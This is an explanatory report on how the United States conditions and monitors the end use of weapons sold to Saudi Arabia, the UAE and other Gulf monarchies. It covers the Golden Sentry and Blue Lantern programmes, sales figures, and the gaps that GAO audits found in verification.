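# End-use monitoring and conditions on US weapons sold to Gulf states

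## What Gulf buyers promise when they buy US weapons

The United States sells weapons to the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), the main US law on arms sales, a government must promise before buying US weapons to use them only for certain purposes, to keep them secure, and not to transfer them to anyone else without US consent. End-use monitoring means checking that buyers keep those promises for as long as they hold the weapons. The Pentagon and the State Department share this work and report on it to Congress.

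### Two ways to buy

In a Foreign Military Sale (FMS), the US government is the seller. The State Department decides whether to approve the sale, and the Pentagon carries it out through the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025). The buyer signs no contract with the manufacturer. Under DSCA's published standard terms, the Pentagon either supplies the goods from its own stocks or buys them, generally with the same contract clauses and quality inspections it uses for its own forces, and it makes no profit on the sale. The sale usually includes spare parts, training and technical help.

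The contract for such a sale is the Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA). It lists the goods and services, the price and payment terms, and the buyer's promises. Officials call each signed LOA a "case", which is the unit used in US sales statistics.

In a direct commercial sale, the foreign buyer deals with an American company, which needs an export licence from the State Department. There is no LOA, and the conditions are in the licence and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. For what those regulations class as significant military equipment, the buyer also signs a certificate promising not to re-export or resell the goods without US approval. After the sale, the State Department checks commercial sales through its Blue Lantern programme, while the Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales through Golden Sentry.

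### The promises

Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, sets two conditions for any government-to-government sale. The President must find that selling to the country will strengthen US security and promote world peace, and the buyer must already have agreed to limits on how it uses, transfers and secures the weapons. The Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA), the sale contract, repeats those limits in standard terms, so Saudi Arabia accepts the same basic text as Norway or Japan. Contracts for sensitive weapons include extra notes on storage and record-keeping.

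The first promise concerns purpose. Section 4 of the act, in the same title of the U.S. Code, allows sales to friendly countries solely for these ends:

- internal security
- legitimate self-defence
- preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them
- regional or collective arrangements consistent with the United Nations Charter, or collective measures that the UN has requested
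- public works and development projects by the armed forces of less developed countries

The LOA adds any purpose in a mutual defence agreement or other defence treaty between the two governments, and allows further exceptions by written agreement. The list is generous. Section 4 does not define "legitimate self-defense" or "internal security", and a government that goes to war in a neighbouring country at the request of that country's recognised leaders can argue that more than one permitted purpose applies. The standard terms are also softer on the laws of war, because the buyer "agrees" to the permitted purposes but only "notes" its obligations under international humanitarian law and human rights law. A buyer that uses a weapon for a purpose outside the list commits a purpose violation.

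The second promise is not to transfer ownership or possession of the weapons to anyone other than the buyer's own officers, employees or agents without the US government's prior written consent. The promise also covers components, training, plans and technical information, and a related term extends it to copies and derivatives. Lending a vehicle to an allied militia without that consent would violate the promise, even if the buyer's government still owned the vehicle.

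Under the third promise, the buyer must protect the weapons to "substantially the same degree" as the US government would, and failing to do so is a security violation. Because the standard is American rather than local practice, US specialists inspect foreign storage sites against US military rules on locks, fences and guards.

The buyer also agrees to let the US check that it is complying with all three. It must allow scheduled inspections and physical inventories when the US asks for them, and open its stock records. Under a separate term, the US keeps the right to verify reports that a buyer has used weapons for an unauthorised purpose. DSCU, the university that trains the Pentagon's arms-sales staff, teaches in its textbook that the decision to sell depends largely on whether the buyer will accept these conditions.

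The contract gives the United States few remedies once a buyer breaks its promises. The United States may cancel or suspend an LOA in "unusual and compelling circumstances", but only before delivery, and it must then pay its suppliers' termination costs. Ownership normally passes at the manufacturer's loading facility or at a US depot, before the weapons leave the country. The standard terms set no fine for a breach and do not require the buyer to return the weapons. They commit both governments to settle disagreements by consultation and rule out any international tribunal. The heavier sanction, loss of eligibility to buy, comes from the AECA and depends on a finding by the President or Congress.

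### Who does what

The State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs both decides whether to approve a proposed sale and investigates suspected violations. Other parts of the department, including its human rights bureau, advise on proposed sales.

DSCA runs the sales programme and Golden Sentry. According to DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's manual on arms sales, the agency reviews LOAs to make sure they contain the right monitoring terms, sends teams to assess how well embassies and buyers comply, and drafts the annual report to Congress. The Army, Navy and Air Force certify the buyer's storage sites for the most sensitive items. US Central Command, the regional military command for the Gulf, is supposed to review the inspection records every quarter.

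The security cooperation office, the US military staff at the embassy, does most of the inspecting. It is called a military group, or MILGP, in recent Pentagon documents. In Saudi Arabia this office is the US Military Training Mission. Its staff manage the kingdom's purchases, help Saudi officials with requests to transfer or dispose of equipment, take inventories, and report possible violations. These duties are in some tension, because the officers who must report a Saudi breach also depend on good relations with the Saudi military for their daily work.

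DSCA's manual describes monitoring as a responsibility shared by the US and the buyer's government. The buyer becomes responsible for safeguarding the weapons when it takes title to them.

The President must notify Congress of proposed sales above certain values. For Gulf buyers, Congress then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto. The President can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Senior members of the foreign affairs committees can informally delay a sale by placing a hold on it, which requires no finding of wrongdoing.

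### How much the Gulf buys

The fullest public account of Saudi and Emirati purchases is *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. In the report, Foreign Military Sales agreements with the two countries total $54.2 billion for fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Saudi Arabia signed 197 agreements worth $44.6 billion, and the UAE signed 55 worth $9.6 billion. Individual agreements ranged from $20,000 to $7.9 billion. Missiles, including both air-defence interceptors and weapons for striking ground targets, made up 34 percent of the total value, and equipment maintenance made up 14 percent.

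The State Department also authorised $19 billion of direct commercial sales to Saudi Arabia and $13 billion to the UAE for fiscal years 2015 to 2020. The commercial channel, which Golden Sentry inspectors do not monitor, was therefore the larger one for the UAE, even though the licence figures cover one year less. Commercial sales make up an even larger share worldwide. Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* gives a total of $331.2 billion, of which $226.8 billion was commercial.

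Both countries pay for their FMS purchases with their own money, so Washington has little military aid to withhold from them. Its leverage lies mainly in the weapons, spare parts and support it provides. That leverage is limited because Russia, France and China also sell to the region, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales in the Middle East* points out.

DSCA's *Historical Sales Book* (2026) totals government-to-government sales since 1950, including later amendments to old contracts. The six Gulf monarchies account for about $302 billion, a quarter of the world total.

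| Buyer | Fiscal years 1950–2024 ($ billion) | Of which 2020–2024 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 181.9 | 7.6 |
| Qatar | 39.5 | 0.7 |
| Kuwait | 34.7 | 9.1 |
| UAE | 33.5 | 4.8 |
| Bahrain | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Oman | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Kuwait outspent Saudi Arabia in the last five of those years, and spent more than half of its $9.1 billion in 2024. Qatar did nearly all its buying before 2020. Bahrain buys much less, but steadily. Al-Monitor's *US approves $1.4B in military sales to Saudi Arabia, Bahrain* (2025) reported that the US approved another $445 million in sales to Bahrain that December.

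These figures end before the surge in sales that came with the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Iranian missiles and drones hit several Gulf states, and Washington quickly approved new sales. Defense Daily's *State Department Okays $17 Billion In FMS Deals For Middle East Partners* describes a package for Kuwait, the UAE and Jordan that included $8 billion for eight air-defence radars and related equipment for Kuwait. Defense Daily also reported a later round of more than $8.6 billion, approved under an emergency designation, that included $4 billion of Patriot interceptors for Qatar and a $2.5 billion battle command system for Kuwait. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's determination, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026), also covered Patriot interceptors for Bahrain and the UAE. The Jerusalem Post, citing Bloomberg, reported that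 the total for those four Gulf states and Israel had grown to $25.8 billion because the administration was treating additional sales as changes to earlier approvals.

The US approved sales to Saudi Arabia separately in 2026. Early in the year, it approved $9 billion of Patriot missiles and $3 billion of support for F-15 fighters, according to Airforce Technology. In July, it approved $1.96 billion of precision-guided weapons, days after Saudi Arabia and Yemen's Houthi movement traded fire and ended a four-year truce, according to Breaking Defense's *US clears nearly $2 billion in precision weapons for Saudi Arabia* (2026). Nukta's *US approves $5 billion sale of precision bombs and guidance kits* (2026) reported a September approval for $5 billion of bombs and more than 10,000 guidance kits. These approvals total about $19 billion, over two-fifths of what the kingdom signed for in the seven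 years that GAO studied. The comparison is loose because an approval only allows a contract to be signed, and its value is an estimate.

The Stimson Center's *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* notes that the quantity and value of Foreign Military Sales transfers below the threshold for notifying Congress are not public.

### Yemen and Khashoggi

Two events turned the conditions on Gulf sales into a political dispute in Washington, and both led to pauses in sales. In 2015 a Saudi-led coalition, with the UAE as a main partner, went to war in Yemen after the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement, took the capital. According to GAO, the UN estimates that the coalition had carried out about 23,000 airstrikes by August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians.

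In October 2018, Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for the Washington Post, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. US intelligence later assessed that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation. The killing became a leading reason for members of Congress to oppose Saudi sales, although the promises in an LOA govern US-supplied weapons and services, not how a buyer treats its critics.

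### Condition, verification and enforcement

Whether a sale carried a condition, whether anyone checked compliance, and whether a breach had a consequence are separate questions. Suppose Saudi Arabia buys a hundred missiles through FMS and fires forty. Its promise about how it will use them covers all hundred. An American officer can visit the bunker, check the serial numbers of the remaining sixty and examine the locks, which is good evidence that the kingdom has kept and guarded those missiles. The visit does not show what the other forty hit, or whether hitting it was legitimate self-defence. If evidence of misuse turns up elsewhere, Saudi Arabia faces no penalty unless the President or Congress imposes one.

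Section 4 has limited the purposes of sales since 1968, but Congress did not require a programme to monitor end use until 1996. Agreements made after November 1999 must also preserve the US right to verify credible reports of misuse. The monitoring programme need only provide "reasonable assurance", and only "to the extent practicable", that buyers are complying with the limits on use, transfer and security.

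## How the Pentagon checks weapons after delivery

The Pentagon runs the Golden Sentry programme to meet the monitoring requirement that Congress added to the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) in 1996. The programme took some years to get working rules. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM) Responsibilities in Support of the Department of Defense*, a memorandum from December 2002, assigned duties to each Pentagon body and divided all monitoring into two categories, routine and enhanced, which are still used. Tome Walters, who signed it, wrote that the programme would recognise buyers with good export controls and identify those that did not comply with US policy.

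An early DSCA policy on inspection visits came with a checklist for only one weapon, the shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missile. The agency planned similar lists for other sensitive items. Stingers were a natural place to start because one person can carry and hide one. Chapter 8 of the Security Assistance Management Manual, the Pentagon's arms-sales manual, contains the current rules, which are still strictest for weapons that a thief could carry off or a rival could copy.

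### Routine monitoring

Everything the US sells government to government gets routine monitoring unless DSCA designates it for closer monitoring. Security cooperation office staff look at US-supplied equipment while visiting the buyer's bases on other business. They also talk to embassy colleagues and use any other available information. DSCA requires them to do this at least once a quarter and to record each observation on a form in the Security Cooperation Information Portal, the database for these sales. Local embassy staff and US contractors may also do routine checks if a US official manages them.

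The quarterly minimum applies to each office, not to each weapon or type of weapon. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a study of how the government handles suspected violations, describes the requirement as at least one check of a US-supplied article each quarter. GAO staff were present for one such check, in which officers visiting a foreign base saw some US-supplied helicopters undergoing maintenance and afterwards filled in a form recording that they had found no violation. An office in a country with hundreds of American aircraft and thousands of vehicles could meet the minimum with four such observations a year.

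Officials sometimes find problems during routine monitoring. At another post, an official noticed markings on US-supplied vehicles which suggested that the buyer had moved them to a unit the United States had not authorised. Noticing such signs depends on an officer being in the right place and knowing what the contract allows. To help officers know what is allowed, the database includes a report on each country's purchases in the main categories, including tanks, aircraft, drones, warships, "select missiles" and bombs.

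The security cooperation office has an extra instruction for white phosphorus and cluster munitions. It should know what the buyer has in stock and how the buyer is using them in operations, and it should report any sign of use outside the agreed terms. For ordinary bombs, the office has only its general duty to report suspected misuse.

### Designation for enhanced monitoring

Under enhanced monitoring, American officials inspect the buyer's storage sites and count the weapons by serial number. DSCA designates some articles for enhanced monitoring in every country. It can also designate an article for a single sale, which officials call "case unique" monitoring. The order line in the contract then carries the code E, for enhanced, instead of the R used for ordinary articles.

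The general list of articles under enhanced monitoring was public until April 2025, when DSCA moved it to a site that only holders of a Pentagon identity card can open (DSCA, *Establishment of the Common Access Card-Enabled SAMM Site*, 2025). Outsiders must now work out from other documents whether US officials count a given weapon.

The procedure for adding weapons to the list has changed twice in recent years. DSCA's *Update to Chapter 8 Enhanced End Use Monitoring Designation Process Flow* (2023) responded to a report by the Pentagon's Inspector General by introducing a recurring review of the list and a route for taking articles off it. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), issued in May as policy memorandum 26-79, changed the procedure again. It carries out part of Executive Order 14383, the "America First" arms transfer strategy of February 2026,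 which called for clear criteria on which weapons need enhanced monitoring.

Under the 2026 rules, the Army, Navy, Air Force or another Pentagon body responsible for the sale sends DSCA a recommendation signed by a general, an admiral or a civilian of equivalent rank. DSCA and the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs then review it. DSCA presents the senior signature as a key change, although DSCA's previous version of the chapter already required one at the same level when a service designated an article. The criteria matter more. The service must now consider what would happen if the weapon, or knowledge of it, got into the wrong hands, under three headings:

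- **Critical programme information.** Disclosure of the weapon's protected details could cost the United States a military or intelligence advantage.
- **Embedded cryptography.** An unauthorised transfer could compromise the US military's secure communications.
- **Diversion threat.** The weapon is so easy to carry and conceal that saboteurs, insurgents or terrorists could use it, as with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

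None of the three criteria covers harm that the buyer itself does to civilians. The diversion criterion mentions noncombatants, but only as possible victims of whoever obtains the weapon through an unauthorised transfer. An unguided 2,000-pound bomb therefore scores low on all three, because it contains little secret technology and is too large to conceal easily.

The wording also favours a short list of weapons under enhanced monitoring. A military service may ask for enhanced monitoring because approval of the sale depends on it, or because Pentagon staff need to verify particular security measures. If the reason is the risk of an unauthorised transfer, the yearly count must be "the only reasonably available and necessary measure" against serious damage to national security. DSCA says that enhanced monitoring takes up American and foreign resources, which is a fair reason for restraint.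 Congress's concerns about a proposed sale can also be grounds for a designation, though the result would be more counting and more storage inspections.

Each military service must review every year the articles it has under enhanced monitoring. If the service thinks an article no longer needs the extra checks, a senior officer submits the case to DSCA. If DSCA agrees, the 2026 memorandum provides for removing the enhanced terms from both active and closed contracts. A Gulf government could therefore have lighter obligations for missiles it has held for years.

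All equipment for encrypting communications is subject to enhanced monitoring, but officials keep its records in separate systems. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand check their own holdings, while Americans check those in other countries, including the Gulf states.

### Certified storage, serial numbers and the yearly count

For most enhanced weapons, the checks begin before shipment. The responsible US service must certify the buyer's storage site against US military standards, and DSCA forbids transfers to an uncertified site. If the site falls short, the buyer can correct the problem or compensate for it, for example by adding guards where a fence is too low. The sale contract covers the cost of certification. If the buyer later alters the site so that it no longer meets the rules, it must be certified again. Night-vision devices and encryption equipment are exempt from certification.

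The service also sends DSCA the weapons' serial numbers before shipment, and DSCA enters them in the database. Inspectors check every later count against those numbers.

Within 90 days of delivery, the security cooperation office must find the weapons in the country and match each serial number. It must repeat the count within a year and every year after that. Inspectors must see every enhanced article in the country, not just a sample. Only US citizens employed by the US government may conduct these inspections. At each storage facility, the inspector completes a checklist, reviews the buyer's inventory records, and confirms that any compensating measures are still in place.

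Missiles are usually stored in closed containers, and opening hundreds of them every year takes a lot of work. Where the buyer agrees, inspectors can fasten the containers with Golden Sentry seals, which are cables and labels that DSCA supplies. One officer told GAO that he always checked the seals and, if one was broken, examined the missile for signs of tampering. Inspectors who use this shortcut are relying partly on the seals for their count, which is therefore only as reliable as US control over the seal supply. For this reason, DSCA requires US government personnel to keep the seals in their possession.

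If a missile is with a deployed unit or back in the United States for repair on the day of the count, the office marks it as unavailable and must count it within 90 days of its return. The rules therefore allow a missile on a long deployment to go more than a year without an American seeing it.

After an inspection, the office sends the buyer formal notice of its findings and asks for a report within 60 days on what the buyer is doing about them. The office has 72 hours to tell DSCA and the responsible service about problems at a storage site. It must report a lost weapon immediately and forward the buyer's written account within 30 days. Officials at one office told GAO that an inventory had found some night-vision devices missing.

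The evidence is weakest at the end of a weapon's life. US staff must watch the destruction of an enhanced weapon that a buyer scraps, but they can accept documents for a routine one. A fired missile leaves nothing to inspect. The office has to verify that the buyer gives timely notice of enhanced missiles fired in tests, training or combat, and it changes the database entry to "expended". The manual does not require it to confirm independently that the firing took place. If a buyer gave a missile away and reported it as fired, the yearly count would not reveal this, and the United States would have to find out through intelligence or because the missile turned up elsewhere.

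The count also depends on access to the weapons. Several security cooperation offices told GAO that active conflict or host government restrictions had kept them from sites holding enhanced weapons.

### Visits from headquarters

DSCA's own teams make three kinds of visit. A familiarisation visit helps the buyer and the security cooperation office set up a monitoring programme, for example when a new weapon is about to arrive, and involves no inspection. The main inspection is the compliance assessment visit. DSCA plans these visits two years ahead and chooses countries partly by risk, the quantity and type of weapons, past compliance and regional stability. It also considers whether a team can save money by visiting several countries in one trip.

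The manual sets out the timetable for a compliance visit in detail:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start of the fiscal year | DSCA issues the schedule; the security cooperation office tells the buyer that a visit is coming |
| 90 days before | DSCA lists the weapons it wants to see |
| 80 days before | The office finds out where they are and drafts an itinerary |
| 70 days before | The office sends a map of the sites and may suggest additions to the list or deletions from it |
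| 60 days before | DSCA issues formal notice with the dates, the team and the final list |
| 30 days before | DSCA sends the message seeking clearance to enter the country |
| 15 days before | The office confirms access and makes sure that base commanders have their orders |
| Within 15 working days after | The team leader submits the final report, with ratings, for approval |
| Within 90 days of receiving the report | The office states in writing what it has done about each finding |

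During the visit, the team reviews records, inspects storage sites and takes inventories. It then rates the buyer and the American office separately as Outstanding, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement or Unsatisfactory. Outstanding is a recent addition to the scale, which had only the other three ratings in 2023.

The effect of the long notice depends on what the team is looking for. With three months' warning, a buyer can mend a fence or update its paperwork, so the team may see a site in better order than usual, but the buyer cannot easily produce a missing missile with the right serial number. Notice weakens a search far more when the item is movable, such as a vehicle on loan to a militia, which the buyer could call back for the week. The office under assessment also proposes the itinerary and can recommend dropping weapons from the list, although DSCA makes the final decision. All this planning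 has a practical purpose, because the inspectors cannot enter foreign military bases without permission. If the buyer does not give them proper entry credentials, the penalty in the manual is an unfavourable report.

The buyer's rating covers cooperation with inspectors, security at storage sites, honest reporting of losses and timely requests to dispose of equipment. It also covers how the buyer has handled potential violations, but only those that inspectors find during the visit or that the security cooperation office has already reported. The rating could therefore leave out a buyer's conduct in a war if neither the inspectors nor the office had raised it.

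Compliance visits have uncovered few suspected violations. As of February 2025, DSCA had recorded 158 incidents worldwide. According to GAO, DSCA officials had identified potential violations on these visits in four instances, while 12 had come from news reports and social media. These counts somewhat understate the value of the visits, which are also meant to keep the local offices up to standard, and a buyer that expects a visit may take better care of its weapons.

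When travel is difficult, DSCA can carry out a virtual compliance assessment, in which headquarters staff follow the same timetable from the United States. DSCA concedes in the manual that a virtual assessment is less thorough than an in-person one.

The third kind of visit is a focused verification assessment, which DSCA's director can order when intelligence or another source indicates that a buyer may be breaking its terms. GAO's *Yemen*, the 2022 report on sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, describes two tools, a focused check on particular weapons and an investigation visit. The current chapter includes only the focused assessment. DSCA specifies which weapons to examine, how many, where, and by what date. The local office usually carries out the assessment, although DSCA may send its own people.

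A focused assessment follows the procedures for the weapon's existing level of monitoring. For a missile under enhanced monitoring, that means matching serial numbers and inspecting the storage site. Routine monitoring requires much less, and there may be no earlier count to compare with. An assessment ordered after a suspicious airstrike would therefore have little information to draw on if the bomb was under routine monitoring.

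### When inspectors cannot reach the weapons

A regional commander or an ambassador can declare an area unsafe for American personnel. The declaration keeps inspectors out but does not change the monitoring rules. With DSCA's permission, the security cooperation office records the weapons there as unavailable because of security concerns and uploads proof of the declaration.

A declaration by DSCA's director changes the rules for an area, including those on counting weapons and reporting potential violations. Before weapons under enhanced monitoring enter the area, a designated US official must count all of them by serial number. After that, DSCA may allow the buyer to count them itself and report the results. The regional command must explain the danger in a memorandum signed by a general or someone of equal rank, and the buyer must sign a description of how it will count and report. Weapons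 that the United States gave away also need a signed control plan, but purchased weapons do not because the sale contract already contains the necessary promises.

The buyer's report must give each weapon's serial number, the date someone saw it, and whether it is active, expended, destroyed or lost. The evidence can come from approved barcode scanners, inventory sheets or the receipts units sign when they take weapons into the field. The database lists these weapons as "Observed by Partner Nation" so that nobody mistakes the buyer's count for an American one.

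DSCA introduced self-reporting in 2022, and GAO describes it as a complement to direct observation by US officials. A barcode scan is decent evidence that a particular missile, or at least its label, was in front of a scanner on a given day. But the buyer decides what to scan and also writes the reports on losses and firings. A government that had passed a missile to a friendly militia would have a strong motive to report it as fired. Officials in the security cooperation offices told GAO that some countries are more willing or able than others to report their own potential violations.

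The question is relevant to the Gulf after the Iranian attacks of 2026. The chapter does not name the areas covered by either kind of declaration. DSCA decides case by case and issues separate guidance for each.

### An illustration: air-to-air missiles and guided bombs

Two hypothetical purchases, with invented numbers, illustrate the difference between the two levels. Saudi Arabia signs one contract for 200 AMRAAMs, radar-guided missiles that fighters fire at other aircraft, and another for 1,000 bombs with Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) kits. According to Janes, a JDAM kit turns an unguided bomb into an accurately guided one.

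The missiles are under enhanced monitoring. GAO names them as an example, and DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 166* requires a special note on enhanced monitoring in every contract that includes them.

The level of monitoring for the bombs is less certain because the official list is no longer public, but an ordinary JDAM probably gets routine monitoring. The manual includes "bombs" among the categories in its report for routine checks. When DSCA moved its special contract notes to the restricted site in 2025, it published their titles, which include AMRAAM, several other missiles and one advanced guided bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb II, but not JDAM. DSCA could still require stricter monitoring for a particular sale, and separate notes on secure GPS equipment might add controls for parts of the guidance kit.

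The missile contract includes the enhanced code and the special note. US inspectors visit two Saudi bunkers and certify them after the Saudis replace some locks. DSCA has all 200 serial numbers before the missiles leave the United States. Within 90 days of delivery, an officer from the US Military Training Mission matches every missile to its serial number and seals the containers. At the next yearly count, the officer finds 170 missiles in the bunkers with their seals intact. Ten are with a deployed squadron, and Saudi reports list the other 20 as fired at drones. The officer marks those 20 as expended and makes a note to count the ten within 90 days of the squadron's return.

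The bombs carry the routine code, so the enhanced rules on certification and counting do not apply. The Pentagon still requires a transport plan before delivery and may survey the destination, and Saudi Arabia is still bound by its promise to keep the bombs secure. Some months later, an officer visiting an air base for a meeting about aircraft maintenance sees racks of the bombs through an open door and files a form. This meets the quarterly requirement, as would seeing a row of American trucks. Over the winter, the Saudi air force drops 600 of the bombs. The office's duty to check that the buyer reports firings covers only missiles under enhanced monitoring, so the office may not know how many bombs were dropped.

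At the end of the year, the officer could answer these questions from the required checks:

| Question | 200 missiles | 1,000 guided bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Did they all arrive? | Yes, matched by serial number | No required count after delivery |
| How many are left? | 170 seen, and 10 still to count | Unknown, unless the buyer volunteers it |
| Is the storage secure? | Certified at the start and inspected since | Known only from chance observation |
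| Has anyone tampered with them? | No broken seals on the 170 | Unknown |
| How many has the buyer used? | 20, on the buyer's word | Unknown, unless the buyer volunteers it |
| What did they hit? | Drones, on the buyer's word | Unknown |

The gaps in the second column matter more than those in the first because the bombs could hit a market or a hospital. AMRAAMs are used against aircraft, and the missiles in the bunker are of most interest to a foreign intelligence service. Officials told GAO that neither level of monitoring is intended to show whether or how Saudi Arabia and the UAE used American equipment in Yemen.

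Moving the bombs to the enhanced level would close part of the gap but add to inspectors' work. They would have to account each year for more than 10,000 weapons from just the JDAM sale that Washington approved for Saudi Arabia in September 2026. They would also learn how fast the kingdom was using the bombs, and a sudden drop in the stock could prompt American officials to ask where they had gone.

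## How often weapons in the Gulf were checked

Between 2015, when the Saudi-led coalition went to war in Yemen, and October 2021, Pentagon headquarters teams made one compliance assessment visit to Saudi Arabia and one to the UAE, according to a footnote in GAO's 2022 report. GAO also counted one focused verification in Saudi Arabia, on missiles dropped into Yemen, and one in the UAE, on armoured vehicles. The team made the UAE compliance visit alongside the focused verification there, so the same allegation may have prompted both.

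Each security cooperation office must now make at least one routine observation a quarter. Had this rule applied throughout fiscal years 2015 to 2021, an office could have met it with 28 observations. In Saudi Arabia, that would be about one for every seven of the 197 sales agreements the kingdom signed in those years, and a single agreement can cover thousands of bombs. The offices may well have done more, and the most sensitive weapons were counted separately each year.

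Headquarters teams had visited somewhat more often in the years before the war. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011), an audit of end-use monitoring in all six Gulf monarchies, lists seven compliance visits in fiscal years 2005 to 2011. Teams went twice to Bahrain and Saudi Arabia and once each to Kuwait, Oman and the UAE, or about one visit per country every five years. They did not go to Qatar, whose only FMS equipment under enhanced monitoring was encryption gear that other agencies check. The two Saudi visits covered different forces, the National Guard in 2006 and the Ministry of Defense and Aviation in 2008.

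DSCA planned further compliance visits to Saudi Arabia and Qatar for fiscal year 2021, according to the National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020*, a summary of the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. GAO's total allows for only one Saudi visit up to October 2021, so either that was the planned visit or the planned visit was delayed.

### The yearly counts in 2011

Most checking is the work of the local offices, and the fullest public picture of it in the Gulf is still GAO's 2011 audit. The auditors went to Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, watched officials check missiles and night-vision devices, and interviewed the responsible officers in the other four countries by phone. They also analysed DSCA's database, which on 23 August 2011 contained 14,367 articles under enhanced monitoring in the Gulf, not counting encryption equipment:

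| Article | Seen by US staff | Not seen | Used or disposed of | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-vision devices | 7,964 | 2,521 | 14 | 50 |
| TOW-2B anti-tank missiles | 1,366 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| Javelin anti-tank missiles and launch units | 863 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missiles | 349 | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| AIM-9X air-to-air missiles | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and gripstocks | 99 | 0 | 888 | 0 |
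| Harpoon anti-ship missiles | 36 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrared countermeasures for large aircraft | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

US staff had seen slightly more than 80 percent of the articles that the buyers had not used, scrapped or lost. They had seen all but 34 of the 2,867 missiles and launch components, but only a little over three quarters of the night-vision devices. Most of the unseen devices were in Saudi Arabia, and officers reported that they were deployed or otherwise unavailable. Soldiers take goggles with them, whereas a missile usually stays in its bunker until someone fires it. In early 2011, Pentagon staff had to visit 29 locations over five weeks to count the Saudi National Guard's roughly 4,000 devices.

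The figures for losses may not be reliable. In 2007 the State Department told Congress that Kuwait had lost 115 night-vision devices bought through FMS. Four years later, the database showed fewer than half as many lost devices for the whole Gulf. Kuwait may have found some of its missing devices by then, or the database may have been incomplete.

GAO also could not establish whether officers had done the earlier counts on time. The database held the inspection history of each serial number, but DSCA could not produce a record for a whole country without working through thousands of lines by hand. In July 2011 the agency added a function to produce country-wide records, but only for counts from then on. The 80 percent figure therefore covers one point in time and is little evidence of how regularly officers had done counts in previous years.

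There was little written evidence of the other checks. Inspectors had checklists for storage security, but five of the six responsible officers in the Gulf told GAO that they used them only as a loose guide, and most did not fill them in. Only one of the six kept records of routine monitoring. The officers had no formal duty to keep such records, because DSCA had passed on its instructions through newsletters, meetings and visits. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to require documentation, and a rule introduced after the audit now requires officers to record each routine observation on a form.

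Pentagon officials were firmer about security plans for night-vision devices. Buyers had to submit a plan for securing and accounting for the devices within 30 days of accepting the contract. When the Saudi Ministry of Defense and Aviation had not submitted one by February 2011, the Pentagon stopped considering it for further sales of the devices. The ministry supplied its plan in May, and the Pentagon resumed considering it for sales. The UAE had bought more than 300 devices since 2008 without supplying a plan for most of its armed forces, and DSCA raised the matter during its 2010 compliance visit. In October 2011 the agency warned that it would stop recommending sales unless the plan arrived by the end of the year. The Saudi case is a small example of a condition that worked. The breach was easy to establish, the sanction affected only night-vision devices, and the ministry could end it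 by submitting the plan.

### How Blue Lantern works

Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for direct commercial sales, has no fixed list of weapons that officials must always inspect and no yearly count. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses these exports, selects individual transactions for checking when they raise warning flags. GAO describes three kinds:

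- **The buyer or user**, for example an unfamiliar company or one with a bad business record.
- **The goods**, such as night-vision devices, drones or cruise missile technology.
- **The route**, for example shipment through several countries or a vague delivery address.

Staff also compare the parties to each application with a watch list. The list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal year 2025, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the programme's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Staff reviewed 173,514 name matches that year, so a match does not automatically lead to a check.

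When the directorate wants a check, it cables the US embassy with questions about the transaction. In a pre-licence check, made before the department decides on the application, embassy staff find out whether the foreign company is genuine, whether the named user ordered the goods, and whether the storage is secure. A post-shipment check is meant to confirm that the goods reached the right user and that the user is handling them as the licence requires. The department can also make a check between licensing and shipment if new information raises doubts, but it made none of these in the Gulf in fiscal years 2005 to 2010.

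The embassy cables its findings back, and the directorate closes the case as favourable or unfavourable. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report FY2020*, an unfavourable result means that officials could not verify the facts or found that they did not match the application. It is not a finding that someone diverted weapons. In fiscal year 2024 the department closed 123 cases worldwide as unfavourable. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* lists refusal to cooperate as the most common cause, with 32 instances, and includes unauthorised re-export or retransfer among the leading causes, with only four. The department can respond to an unfavourable result by refusing the licence, removing a party from it, adding a name to the watch list or referring the case to its compliance office.

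A favourable result can also be weaker evidence than it seems. GAO examined 13 post-shipment checks on military equipment in the Gulf and found that officials had visited the end user in only three. In five of the other ten they visited an intermediary company, and in most of the ten they asked the buyer's government to confirm that the goods had arrived. For one shipment of night-vision devices to the UAE, the department had asked for serial numbers and a site visit. Fourteen months later the Emirati armed forces faxed the embassy to say that everything had arrived, but did not say how they were using the devices.

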